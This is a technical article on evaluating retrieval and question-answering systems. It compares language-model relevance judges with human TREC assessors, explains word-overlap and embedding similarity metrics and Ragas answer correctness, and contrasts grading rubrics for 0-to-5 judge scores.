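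The two rankings of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 for nDCG over the first 20 passages, which means they ordered about one pair of systems in 18 differently. The study concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace human labels for measuring systems' average performance. Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of its eight authors, had argued against fully automatic labelling.

UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors. It gave a grade of 2 or 3 to about 110 passages per question, while the assessors gave those grades to about 84. Precision over all graded passages would be 33% by UMBRELA's labels and 26% by the assessors' labels. Uniform leniency wouldn't change the ranking of systems, but it does make UMBRELA's precision figure too high.

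In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected that tau is high partly because any method can tell the weak systems from the good ones. Among the 20 best systems by human labels, tau falls to 0.51, so the judge puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth by human labels, and the best system by human labels was sixth by UMBRELA's. This objection is serious because researchers and developers mostly want to know whether a good system has become slightly better.

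The defenders' best reply is that 0.51 has no baseline. Any two sets of labels, including labels from two people, agree less about systems whose scores are close. Nobody had a second assessor grade the same questions independently, which the 2024 study lists as a gap in its own analysis. Clarke and Dietz concede that 27 questions are few and that some of the differences may be noise. The number of questions does matter, since the average tau for all systems fell from 0.89 to 0.77 when Upadhyay and colleagues repeated their comparison with random thirds of the 27 questions.

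The human labels also contain apparent mistakes. For a question about high cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked that document as irrelevant, which was surely right. In the older TREC data that the UMBRELA paper examined, a description of the stripes on the Thai flag had the top grade for a question about daily life in Thailand. UMBRELA also makes mistakes, such as giving the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs when the question was how to dispose of electronic devices.

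*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) reports the missing baseline, agreement between people, although for a different task. Three people and OpenAI's o3 model labeled whether captions matched images. The people reached a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68 with one another, and o3 reached 0.57 to 0.61 with each of them, so o3 was slightly worse than an additional person on that task. If the same holds for text passages, a good part of the disagreement at TREC 2024 is the ordinary disagreement between any two assessors, but that remains a guess until a second person labels the same passages.

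The 2024 study also had some assessors correct UMBRELA's grades instead of grading from scratch. On single questions, rankings based on the corrected grades agreed with UMBRELA's more closely (average tau of 0.72) than rankings based on independent grades did (0.55). Part of the gap may be chance, because the two sets of grades covered different questions. People may also tend to leave a grade alone once they have seen it. Evaluators who want to check a model's grades against human ones should hide the model's grades from the assessors.

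### When the judge also ranks the passages

Many retrieval systems now use a language model for re-ranking. If the same or a similar model then scores the result, the evaluation is circular, because a re-ranker and a judge both read a question and a passage and estimate how relevant the passage is. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested re-rankers as judges, and the re-rankers did better than UMBRELA in around 40% to 50% of cases.

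Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone used the judge as a re-ranker. They re-ordered the passages from every TREC 2024 system by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new rankings with UMBRELA's labels and with human labels. The table gives the tau between the two sets of scores, for systems chosen by their human scores.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After re-ranking by UMBRELA |
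|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The tau of −0.40 for the top five systems after re-ranking deserves little weight. Five systems form ten pairs, and this value means that the judge reversed seven of them, which could easily happen by chance when the systems are close. There is also no figure for the top five before re-ranking. Within the top 20, re-ranking lowered an already poor tau only slightly. The drop from 0.85 to 0.63 over 60 systems is better evidence.

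When UMBRELA both re-ranked the passages and scored the results, it gave twelve systems an nDCG above 0.95, which is nearly perfect. Human labels put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. If the judge wrongly gives a passage a 3, it moves that passage to the top of the list when re-ranking and then counts it as a success when scoring. Its scores therefore don't reflect ordering mistakes that it made itself, and they can differ between systems only because the systems retrieved different passages in the first place.

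In the simulation, re-ranking by UMBRELA consistently improved the systems according to the human labels. A judge can therefore be a very useful part of a system, but it is then of little use for measuring that system.

In this simulation the re-ranker and the scorer used exactly the same labels, which is the worst case. The harm from using merely related models is less clear, and *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* notes that few studies have examined it. In one mild example, from TREC 2025, the organisers' baseline used a version of Qwen3 32B as its re-ranker, and a Qwen3 32B model was also one of the judges in the ensemble that produced the automatic labels. The baseline came seventh by both human and automatic labels, so having a related model among the judges gave it no visible advantage. Because the ensemble had several judges, one model's preferences may have had little effect on the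 labels.

In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) at Yale report a less reassuring pattern, which they found while preparing for TREC 2026. They first ordered passages by a weighted mix of signals, giving the most weight to grades from the model Qwen3.5. They then had a GPT-5.6 model reorder the top 30 passages, and scored both orderings with labels from three judges on 22 questions.

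| Judge | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.574 | 0.627 | +0.053 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 0.712 | 0.722 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.635 | 0.620 | −0.015 |

Qwen3.5 preferred the order that its own grades had shaped, and GPT-5.5 preferred the one made by a closely related model. This may be favouritism, but GPT-5.5 is presumably the strongest of the three judges and may have detected a real improvement that a small model missed. Human labels would be needed to tell which explanation is right. A developer who had used only one judge would have had a clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

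### How wrong labels can produce a good ranking

TREC 2025 invited teams to submit relevance labels as well as retrieval results, and compared 36 sets of automatic labels with those of human assessors on 22 questions. The best set, from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, matched the human grade 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Two other sets matched 32% of the grades but had a kappa of about zero, which means they agreed with the assessors about as often as expected by chance.

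Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. One set of GPT-4.1 labels has 21% agreement and a kappa of 0.19. Together these imply a chance agreement of only 2% or 3%, but five grades used equally often would give 20%. Perhaps passages that the model failed to label count as disagreements in one figure but not in the other. The best set's figures imply a chance agreement of about 16%, which is plausible.

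A kappa of 0.21 is low, even for a test as strict as an exact match on five grades. Yet Upadhyay and colleagues call automatic labels a reliable substitute for human ones for comparing systems, and their tables largely support this. The tables list the scores of 46 submitted rankings under both kinds of label. Tau calculated from those scores is about 0.81 among the 20 best systems, far above the 0.51 of the year before.

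Among the ten best systems, the rank correlation is only 0.51. But ten of the eleven reversed pairs involve six systems whose human scores lie within 0.013 of one another, differences too small to establish with 22 questions. So the pattern that Clarke and Dietz found reappears in the 2025 data, but mostly among systems with very similar human scores. The comparison between the two years is loose, because the questions, the judges and the number of passages scored all changed.

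Poor labels can give a good ranking because errors partly cancel when they are averaged. Suppose a judge gives the right yes-or-no label 75% of the time, whichever system found the passage. It accepts three quarters of the relevant passages and a quarter of the irrelevant ones, so a system with a true precision of 0.60 gets

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

and a system with a true precision of 0.50 gets 0.50. The judge has mislabelled one passage in four and halved the gap, but the better system is still ahead. With 22 questions and 30 passages for each, random errors would reverse these two systems only about 2% of the time. If the true precisions were 0.51 and 0.50, random errors would reverse them about 42% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss. (Both figures assume that the two systems return different passages and that the errors are independent.)

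Using a language model as the judge only works if it makes the same kinds of error for every system. A circular evaluation doesn't meet this condition, because the judge's errors favour the systems that share them. Adding more questions doesn't remove this bias.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, show how large the effect of averaging can be. They ran UMBRELA's prompt on four other models, using data from earlier years of TREC, and compared the results with published GPT-4o results. The kappa values are for all four grades.

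| Judge | 2020: kappa | 2020: tau | 2023: kappa | 2023: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

FLAN-T5-large has only 783 million parameters, and its grades were barely better than chance, but it still ordered 93% of the pairs of systems correctly on the 2023 data. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people less often than GPT-4o did but had a higher tau. A tau of 0.9 over a wide range of systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a relevant passage, since a judge that mostly can't may score nearly as high.

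The judge ranks systems less reliably on a single question, because there is much less averaging. In the 2024 data, tau was 0.89 when each system's score was averaged over all 27 questions, but only 0.55 on a typical single question, where the judge put more than a fifth of system pairs in the wrong order. A developer who wants to know why one answer went wrong is better off reading the passages than relying on their labels.

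Agreement between judge and human rankings can also depend on the metric. The 2024 and 2025 comparisons used nDCG and recall, and neither reports a tau for plain precision. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier work on Portuguese collections, in which judge and human labels gave similar system rankings for nDCG but not for precision or recall over the first ten passages. This may be because yes-or-no labels treat a barely adequate passage and an excellent one as equal, which leaves less information to distinguish the systems and gives more weight to the judge's errors on borderline passages. The often-quoted 0.89 therefore may not apply to retrieval precision.

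### The same passages, different scores

A judge can also give the same passage different scores. Saad and colleagues compared seven models on 100 questions about companies' sustainability reports. All seven used the same retriever, which returned one passage per question, so every model received the same text. The retrieval scores should therefore have been identical, but the context precision that the judge calculated using the reference answer ranged from 0.830 to 0.878 across the seven models.

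This metric compares the passage with the reference answer and doesn't use the system's answer, which counts against the paper's suggestion that the judge may have reacted to the style of some answers. The two lowest scores belong to two Gemma 4 models that the researchers ran later, in a separate batch, and these two match exactly on all four retrieval metrics. The other five models score between 0.860 and 0.878. Something probably changed between the batches, such as a software version or a setting, and affected the score more than the judge's ordinary variation did.

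Missing labels may also be a factor. With one passage per question, each question scores either 0 or 1, so the average over 100 questions can't be 0.878. It could be 86 out of 98, if the judge failed to return a usable label for two questions.

The judge was a 4-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might be more consistent. Still, if a developer had changed the retriever between those two batches, precision would have moved by almost five points for reasons unrelated to the retriever. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring the old and new versions again in the same session, and can measure it by scoring one unchanged version twice.

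### Newer judges disagree about where to draw the line

Newer judges still often disagree with one another, even though models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Irankhah and colleagues compared the grades that GPT-5.5, Ministral 3 and Qwen3.5 gave to the same documents. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same grade between 38% and 57% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.60 and 0.74, so most disagreements were probably by a single grade.

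A difference of one grade between judges can change precision. Ministral 3 gave a 2 or higher to 76% of the documents, and GPT-5.5 did so for 49%. A retriever that returned exactly these documents would have a precision of 0.76 with Ministral 3 as the judge and 0.49 with GPT-5.5. A precision figure from a judge is therefore meaningful only when compared with another from the same judge and prompt.

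In the official TREC 2026 results, for example, Irankhah and colleagues' precision was 0.455, even though they submitted only documents that Qwen3.5 or Ministral 3 had graded at least 2. The official evaluation also used UMBRELA grades and the same cut-off, so precision should have been close to 1 if judges given the same prompt were interchangeable. The team's rule was generous, since it accepted a document when either of two lenient judges approved it, and documents that the official judge never graded may also have lowered the figure.

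Most of the evidence suggests that language model judges are too generous and seldom too strict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges consistently overrate passages that don't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that passage length and surface wording influence their scores. A popular compromise, which *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes as an eventual aim, is to let the model decide where it is confident and send only the doubtful cases to people. If the model makes many of its errors confidently, people will never see those errors.

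Human labels can also be used to train a judge. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) cites work in which small classifiers, each trained on 64 to 256 human labels for one question, agreed with assessors more than prompted language models did. A set of 100 test questions would need 6,400 to 25,600 human labels. The expense might be justified for a research collection that many teams will reuse, but a company tuning its own chatbot would be unlikely to pay for it.

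More direct evidence should come from TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 track that compares different kinds of judge with manual relevance labelling and closed to submissions on 14 October. Until those results are available, the most defensible use of a judge is what *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) proposes: treating the judge's labels as a noisy signal for choosing which versions of a system people should evaluate. TREC 2026 divided the work in a similar way, using UMBRELA's grades to calculate precision scores for 82 questions, while human assessors checked 25 questions for the facts that the retrieved documents should contain.

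## How is an answer's similarity to a reference calculated without a judge?

The simplest similarity formulas count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer, and later ones use small language models to compare meanings. Unlike a judge, a formula always gives the same text the same score. These formulas are fairly good at detecting answers on the wrong topic, but they often fail to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one on the same topic.

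### Counting shared words

Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are identical and 0 if they aren't, usually after a program has converted both to lowercase and removed punctuation and articles. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, note that this works well for short facts such as names, but that an answer counts as completely wrong if even one character differs.

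Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are also in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that are also in the answer, and F1 combines the two:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Altman example, after articles are removed, the reference "He is smart and has a great force of will" has nine words and the answer "He is a good founder because he is smart" has eight. They share "he", "is" and "smart", so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/9 and F1 is 0.35, although the answer contains half of the expected content. Only "smart" expresses any of that content. If the answer had called Altman tall instead of smart, it would still have scored 0.24.

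ROUGE-L also considers word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The evaluation toolkit LangCheck converts the length of that sequence into an F1 score between 0 and 1. The longest sequence here is "he is smart". With articles included, the texts have nine and ten words, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (9 + 10), or 0.32.

The table shows how these scores vary with the kind of answer. The reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany", an example from Ragas' *Answer Correctness*.

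| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His birth took place in Germany in 1879 | yes | 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany, in the city of Ulm, and his family moved to Munich the next year | yes | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Einstein was not born in 1879 in Germany | no | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Einstein was born in 1897 in Germany | no | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
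| The documents do not state when Einstein was born | refusal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Both wrong answers score far higher than both correct ones. The refusal gets 0.40 because it repeats words from the question, while "I don't know" would get 0. The longer answer loses points only for its extra words. Reporting recall alone would raise its score to 1.0, but the negated answer would then get 1.0 too.

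### Comparing vectors

BERTScore gives credit for words that are similar without being identical. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. BERTScore matches each word of the answer to the most similar word in the reference and averages the cosine similarities of these pairs to get precision. It calculates recall the same way, starting from the reference's words, and combines the two into an F1 score.

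A simpler method uses an embedding model to turn the whole answer into one vector and the whole reference into another, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors. An evaluator can calculate the reference vectors once and reuse them for every system, which nearly halves the running time, according to Risch and colleagues.

A cross-encoder processes both texts together and outputs a similarity score directly. It can account for how particular words in one text relate to words in the other, but it must process every pair from scratch. Risch and colleagues call their version semantic answer similarity (SAS). Its English model was trained on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5.

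*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) gives an example where the more sophisticated methods help. The reference is "National Football League" and the answer is "the NFL", which human assessors marked as definitely correct. Exact match and token F1 are 0, BERTScore is 0.43, the cosine similarity of the embeddings is 0.50 and SAS is 0.90.

SAS is much less reliable with numbers. It gave the pair "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09, but 0.89 when the order was reversed. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that its scores also differed from human labels on amounts, dates and years, where only the exact value should count. The largest group of correct answers that SAS scored very low involved names, including place names and synonyms.

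### Why contradictions get high scores

Embeddings often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negated version. Cosine similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally.

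The embeddings usually do better than they did on that headline. Across the pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time, so an evaluator using these embeddings would still score a contradiction above a good paraphrase in nearly a quarter of cases.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result for a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and negating one of the sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

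*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to embedding models learning what a word means from the words that usually surround it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts, and so do opposites such as "hot" and "cold", so their vectors end up close together. This helps retrieval, because someone asking whether a drug is safe needs the passage saying that it isn't.

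The vectors seem to contain some information about negation, because Cao made the models considerably better at recognising it by giving more weight to some of the numbers in each vector, without retraining. In an ordinary cosine, topic and sentence structure outweigh a single "not". A changed year probably has a similarly small effect, since it also alters one word and leaves the topic the same. A refusal that repeats the question also stays on topic, so its cosine is likely to be too high.

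The models also leave most of the cosine scale unused. For sentence pairs that people considered almost unrelated, most of Cao's models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

BERTScore has the same problem. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of language models on Greek school exams, found that it gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer. The average BERTScore for every model on both exams was between 64% and 71%, while a judge's averages spanned at least 31% to 84%. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested models on statistics questions, found that BERTScore varied less between models than the other metrics did. The paper interpreted this as consistency, but a score that hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones would also vary little.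 BERTScore also matched human scores much less closely than judges did in that study.

### Ragas's answer correctness

Ragas tries to correct for this by combining embedding similarity with a count of facts. The result is only partly a formula, because a language model has to identify the facts. It sorts statements into true positives (TP, in both texts), false positives (FP, only in the answer) and false negatives (FN, only in the reference), and the program calculates

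factual F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

Ragas uses the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879" as its example. The year is a true positive, Spain is a false positive and Germany is a false negative, so the score is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5. If every statement were sorted correctly, the paraphrase in the earlier table would score 1.0, the answer with the wrong year 0.5, and the negation and the refusal 0. The longer answer would score only 0.67, because Ulm and Munich count as false positives even though they are true.

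The final score is a weighted average:

answer correctness = w₁ × factual F1 + w₂ × embedding similarity

An older version of the Ragas documentation lists default weights of 0.75 for facts and 0.25 for similarity. The metric's current page lists no default, so setting the weights explicitly is safest. A similar metric in another toolkit, Evalite's *Answer Correctness*, also uses 0.75 and 0.25. With those weights, a negated answer with no correct facts and a cosine of 0.95 still scores 0.24.

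Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, tested the two components separately on 715 questions. With one embedding model, average similarity was 0.88 when the system had retrieved the right passage and 0.82 when it had retrieved the wrong one. Factual F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.22. Similarity separated the two groups better than these averages suggest, because its scores varied little. The gap of 0.06 is about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for factual F1.

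The absolute similarity scores were nearly meaningless, though. With another embedding model, answers based on the wrong passage averaged 0.61. After the researchers adapted that model to telecom text, answers based on the right passage averaged only 0.57.

Telecom experts also checked the answers. When factual F1 was above 0.7, they judged 87% to 96% of answers correct, depending on the answering model. When it was below 0.3, they judged 72% to 79% wrong, so more than a fifth of these low-scoring answers were right.

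The weights can change which system scores highest. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) weighted the two components equally. The last two columns of the table show the results recalculated with other weights.

| Model | Factual F1 | Similarity | Rank at 0.5/0.5 | Rank at 0.75/0.25 | Rank on facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
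| SeaLLMs | 0.352 | 0.836 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 0.380 | 0.648 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-SEA-LION | 0.217 | 0.766 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.303 | 0.661 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sailor2 | 0.258 | 0.606 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Llama-SEA-LION got the fewest facts right but ranks third when facts and similarity are weighted equally, because its answers resemble the references. For most uses, the factual part is more informative on its own. Ragas' *Metrics* lists the factual part as a separate score called factual correctness, which an evaluator can also set to recall so that true additions such as Ulm don't lower the score. The same page recommends a cross-encoder for the similarity score, but the default is an ordinary embedding model.

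### Agreement with human assessors

Risch and colleagues compared these methods' scores with human similarity ratings on pairs of short answers. The table gives Pearson correlations for two English datasets, with each dataset split by whether the two answers shared any words.

| Method | SQuAD, shared words | SQuAD, none shared | NQ-open, shared words | NQ-open, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
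| Token F1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore (untrained) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| SAS | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

SAS is the best in every column. But in the SQuAD pairs, people wrote both answers. NQ-open contains answers from real systems, and 85% of its pairs have no words in common. On those pairs, even SAS has a correlation of only 0.31, which is too weak to trust on a single answer.

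These answers were also very short, whereas today's systems usually write in sentences. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) had people mark 3,000 answers from modern language models as matching or not matching a reference, then checked how often each method's result matched the human label.

| Method | Same verdict as people |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% |
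| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| Entailment model | 83.6% |
| Entailment model plus string match | 84.5% |

The published figures imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so marking every answer correct would have matched their judgments more often than token F1, ROUGE-L or BERTScore did. Only 42 of the 3,000 answers passed the token F1 cut-off, and all 42 were correct. The cut-off was much of the problem, since long correct answers rarely get a high F1 and a lower cut-off would have let more of them through.

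The entailment model is a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Balamurali and Cheng gave it the question and used it to test whether the answer implies the reference. This suits two of the hard cases in the Einstein table, because a longer correct answer still implies the reference and a negated one doesn't. The string match adds credit when the reference appears word for word in the answer. The combined method beat GPT-4o by only 27 answers, but it needs far less computing power. The paper's abstract gives the method's accuracy as 89.9%, while its results give 84.5%. The method still misses partly correct answers.

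Word counting can do much better at comparing whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests models on questions about local knowledge, found correlations above 0.85 between string-overlap scores and human judgments of systems' average correctness. Many of its answers are names, which leave little room for rewording. BERTScore did worse than string overlap, and a Llama 3.3 judge did better than both, with correlations above 0.95 in most conditions. On questions about images, the overlap scores' correlations fell to around 0.6 to 0.8, and BERTScore's was sometimes negative.

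### One reference, several right answers

Similarity scores disagree with human judgments partly because of the reference. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus cite earlier work in which just under a third of the answers that didn't match the reference were correct.

Some of these are only differences in wording, which a better similarity method can recognise. Others are different correct answers to the same question. For example, the answer to who won the last World Cup depends on whether the question is about the men's or women's tournament, and on when it is asked. No similarity method can help with these, because the correct answers have different meanings.

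In each SQuAD pair, two people gave accepted answers to the same question about the same text, yet the raters called 57% of the pairs completely dissimilar. The usual share is lower, because Risch and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs with no shared words. Still, a system that gave one person's answer word for word could score close to zero against the other's.

The usual remedy is to collect several references for each question and keep the highest score. SQuAD averages 4.8 references per question, but a company writing its own test set will often have only one. In an example from Risch and colleagues, the source text mentions both "tens of thousands of plants" and "at least 40,000 plant species" in the Amazon region. If "40,000" is the only reference, the answer "tens of thousands" gets a token F1 of 0. Its SAS score is 0.55 and human raters gave it 0.50, which is reasonable for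 a true but vaguer answer.

References can also be too short. Balamurali and Cheng describe a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, with the reference "yes". The system correctly answered that both were American and so had the same nationality, but this answer has no words in common with the reference, and a method that doesn't see the question has almost nothing to compare. An evaluator who plans to use a formula should write references in the form and at the length that the system is likely to produce, and check the lowest-scoring answers for correct ones.

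### When a formula is the better choice

Exact match is the best method when the answer has only one acceptable form, such as a product code, a date in a fixed format or a choice from a list. For quantities, a program can extract the number and check whether it is close enough to the correct one, which avoids the errors that embeddings and cross-encoders make with digits.

Formulas also suit repeated testing. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 versions of a retrieval-augmented system and reported exact match and token F1 alongside scores from a GPT-5.1 judge. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples for faithfulness with the same instructions, the two judges had a kappa of only 0.35. Token F1 doesn't depend on the choice of judge, so if it drops between two tests with the same questions and references, the answers have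 changed, though a person or a judge still has to check whether they got worse.

With longer answers, a formula can still reduce the work. Exact matches rarely need a second look, so a program can accept those and send only the rest to a judge. How much work this saves depends on the length of the answers. *ListQA* (2026) tested list answers, and even though each element is short, its judge agreed with human assessors more often than a ROUGE cut-off did, with a kappa of 0.79. For documents that can't leave a company's computers, an entailment model is probably the best of the options that need little compute, since it is small enough to run locally and came close to human verdicts on full-sentence answers.

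## How does a language model grade an answer from 0 to 5?

A program gives the language model a prompt containing the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and a description of the scale, then reads a number from the model's reply. The same answer can get quite different grades depending on how the prompt describes the scale.

### What the prompt contains

Tonic Validate's prompt for answer similarity is one sentence and a formatting instruction. *Introducing Tonic Validate* quotes the prompt, which instructs the judge to rate how similar in meaning the new answer is to the reference on a scale from 0 to 5, "where 5 means the same and 0 means not similar", and to reply with only a number. The scale has anchors (verbal descriptions attached to grades) only at its ends, so the prompt doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4. The *RAG metrics reference* describes the score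 as a decimal that is usually an integer. Meta (2025) has a similar prompt in the tests for its toolkit Llama Stack, also with a scale from 0 to 5 and two anchors, but for factual correctness instead of similarity.

LlamaIndex's correctness evaluator describes more of its scale, which runs from 1 to 5. *Building Evaluation from Scratch*, from LlamaIndex, prints a prompt that assigns 1 to an irrelevant answer, 2 to 3 to a relevant answer with mistakes, and 4 to 5 to a relevant and fully correct answer. An answer passes if it gets at least 4. These bands cover mistakes but not omissions. The Altman answer names his intelligence but leaves out his force of will. It contains nothing false, so whether it passes depends on whether the judge treats the omission as a mistake.

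The prompt doesn't explain how to choose between 4 and 5 either. An older copy of the code on GitVerse includes one sample reply, which gives 4.0 to an answer that matches the reference but is less concise. A judge that follows the sample would take a point off for wordiness. LlamaIndex's documentation is also inconsistent about the scale, since *Correctness Evaluator*, the page for the TypeScript version, gives the range as 0 to 5.

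DeepEval lets developers write their own bands. The sample rubric in DeepEval's *G-Eval* runs from 0 to 10:

- 0 to 2: factually incorrect
- 3 to 6: mostly correct
- 7 to 9: correct but missing minor details
- 10: entirely correct

A developer can also give the judge evaluation steps. In the page's example, the steps are to check for contradictions with the reference, penalise omissions heavily and tolerate vague language.

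All of these prompts need a reference answer, but some software still returns a score without one. LlamaIndex's *Correctness* inserts a note that no reference was supplied and sends the prompt anyway. The judge then has to grade from its own knowledge, and its score looks like any other. In the toolkit Mastra, a missing reference gives a score of 0 unless the developer makes references mandatory, so a gap in the test set looks like a bad answer.

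The judge can also receive the wrong question. *Building Evaluation from Scratch* ends by grading answers to five randomly chosen questions, and reports that 40% pass. But the code sends the judge the same earlier question, about the name of a model, with every answer. Under the prompt's rules, even a perfect answer to a different question is irrelevant and should get a 1, so the 40% does not measure how well the system answers. Printing a few complete prompts before a large run would catch this kind of error.

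### The six anchors of Semantic Textual Similarity

Researchers were grading similarity in meaning from 0 to 5 long before they used language models as judges. From 2012, an annual competition called Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) tested how well programs could estimate the similarity of two sentences. Tonic Validate's scale has the same range and defines 0 and 5 in nearly the same way, though Ferrara's launch post doesn't give a source for it. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition and an example for every STS grade.

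| Grade | Anchor | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the same meaning | a bird bathes in the sink / a bird washes in a basin |
| 4 | mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | two boys on a couch play video games / two boys play a video game |
| 3 | roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | John is considered a witness, not a suspect / John is no longer a suspect |
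| 2 | not equivalent, but some details in common | they flew out of the nest in groups / they flew into it together |
| 1 | not equivalent, but on the same topic | a woman plays the violin / a young lady enjoys guitar music |
| 0 | completely dissimilar | a dog runs through snow / a racing driver drives through mud |

Under the STS anchors, the Altman answer should get a 3 because half of the reference is missing. LlamaIndex got 4, 4 and 3 for this answer on Tonic Validate's scale, which allows either grade because it describes only the two ends. Anchors replace the vague question of how similar two texts are with a narrower one that a person can check. To defend a 4 under the STS anchors, someone would have to argue that force of will is an unimportant detail, which is difficult when the reference has only two details.

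The narrower question can still be hard, because the line between 3 and 4 depends on which details are important. Cer and colleagues note that the Spanish data from 2014 and 2015 merged those two grades. An evaluator can make this easier by marking the essential facts in each reference answer.

A more serious weakness of the STS anchors for testing question answering is that they measure similarity, not correctness. With the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany", an answer that gives the year as 1897 differs in important information, so it gets a 3, the same as the true but incomplete Altman answer. For most users, a false date is worse than a missing detail. A correct answer that adds Einstein's birthplace, Ulm, would probably get a 4, because in STS an extra detail counts the same as a missing one.

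Some rubrics separate correctness from completeness. Relari uses five grades from 0 to 1 and gives a correct answer 0.75, or 1 if it is also complete. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) defines five bands from 0 to 10 for use with DeepEval. The band from 4 to 6 covers both partial matches and correct answers surrounded by irrelevant text. This makes sense for trivia questions with short answers but would be harsh on a system meant to explain things.

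The table shows which grade each rubric's wording suggests for the Altman answer. Only the Tonic Validate grades come from an actual judge.

| Rubric | Scale | Closest description | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic Validate | 0 to 5 | none | 4, 4 and 3 |
| STS | 0 to 5 | important information is missing | 3 |
| LlamaIndex | 1 to 5 | fully correct, or contains mistakes | 4 to 5, or 2 to 3 |
| DeepEval's sample | 0 to 10 | missing minor details, or mostly correct | 7 to 9, or 3 to 6 |
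| Dado and colleagues | 0 to 10 | partial match | 4 to 6 |
| Relari | 0 to 1 | correct but not complete | 0.75 |

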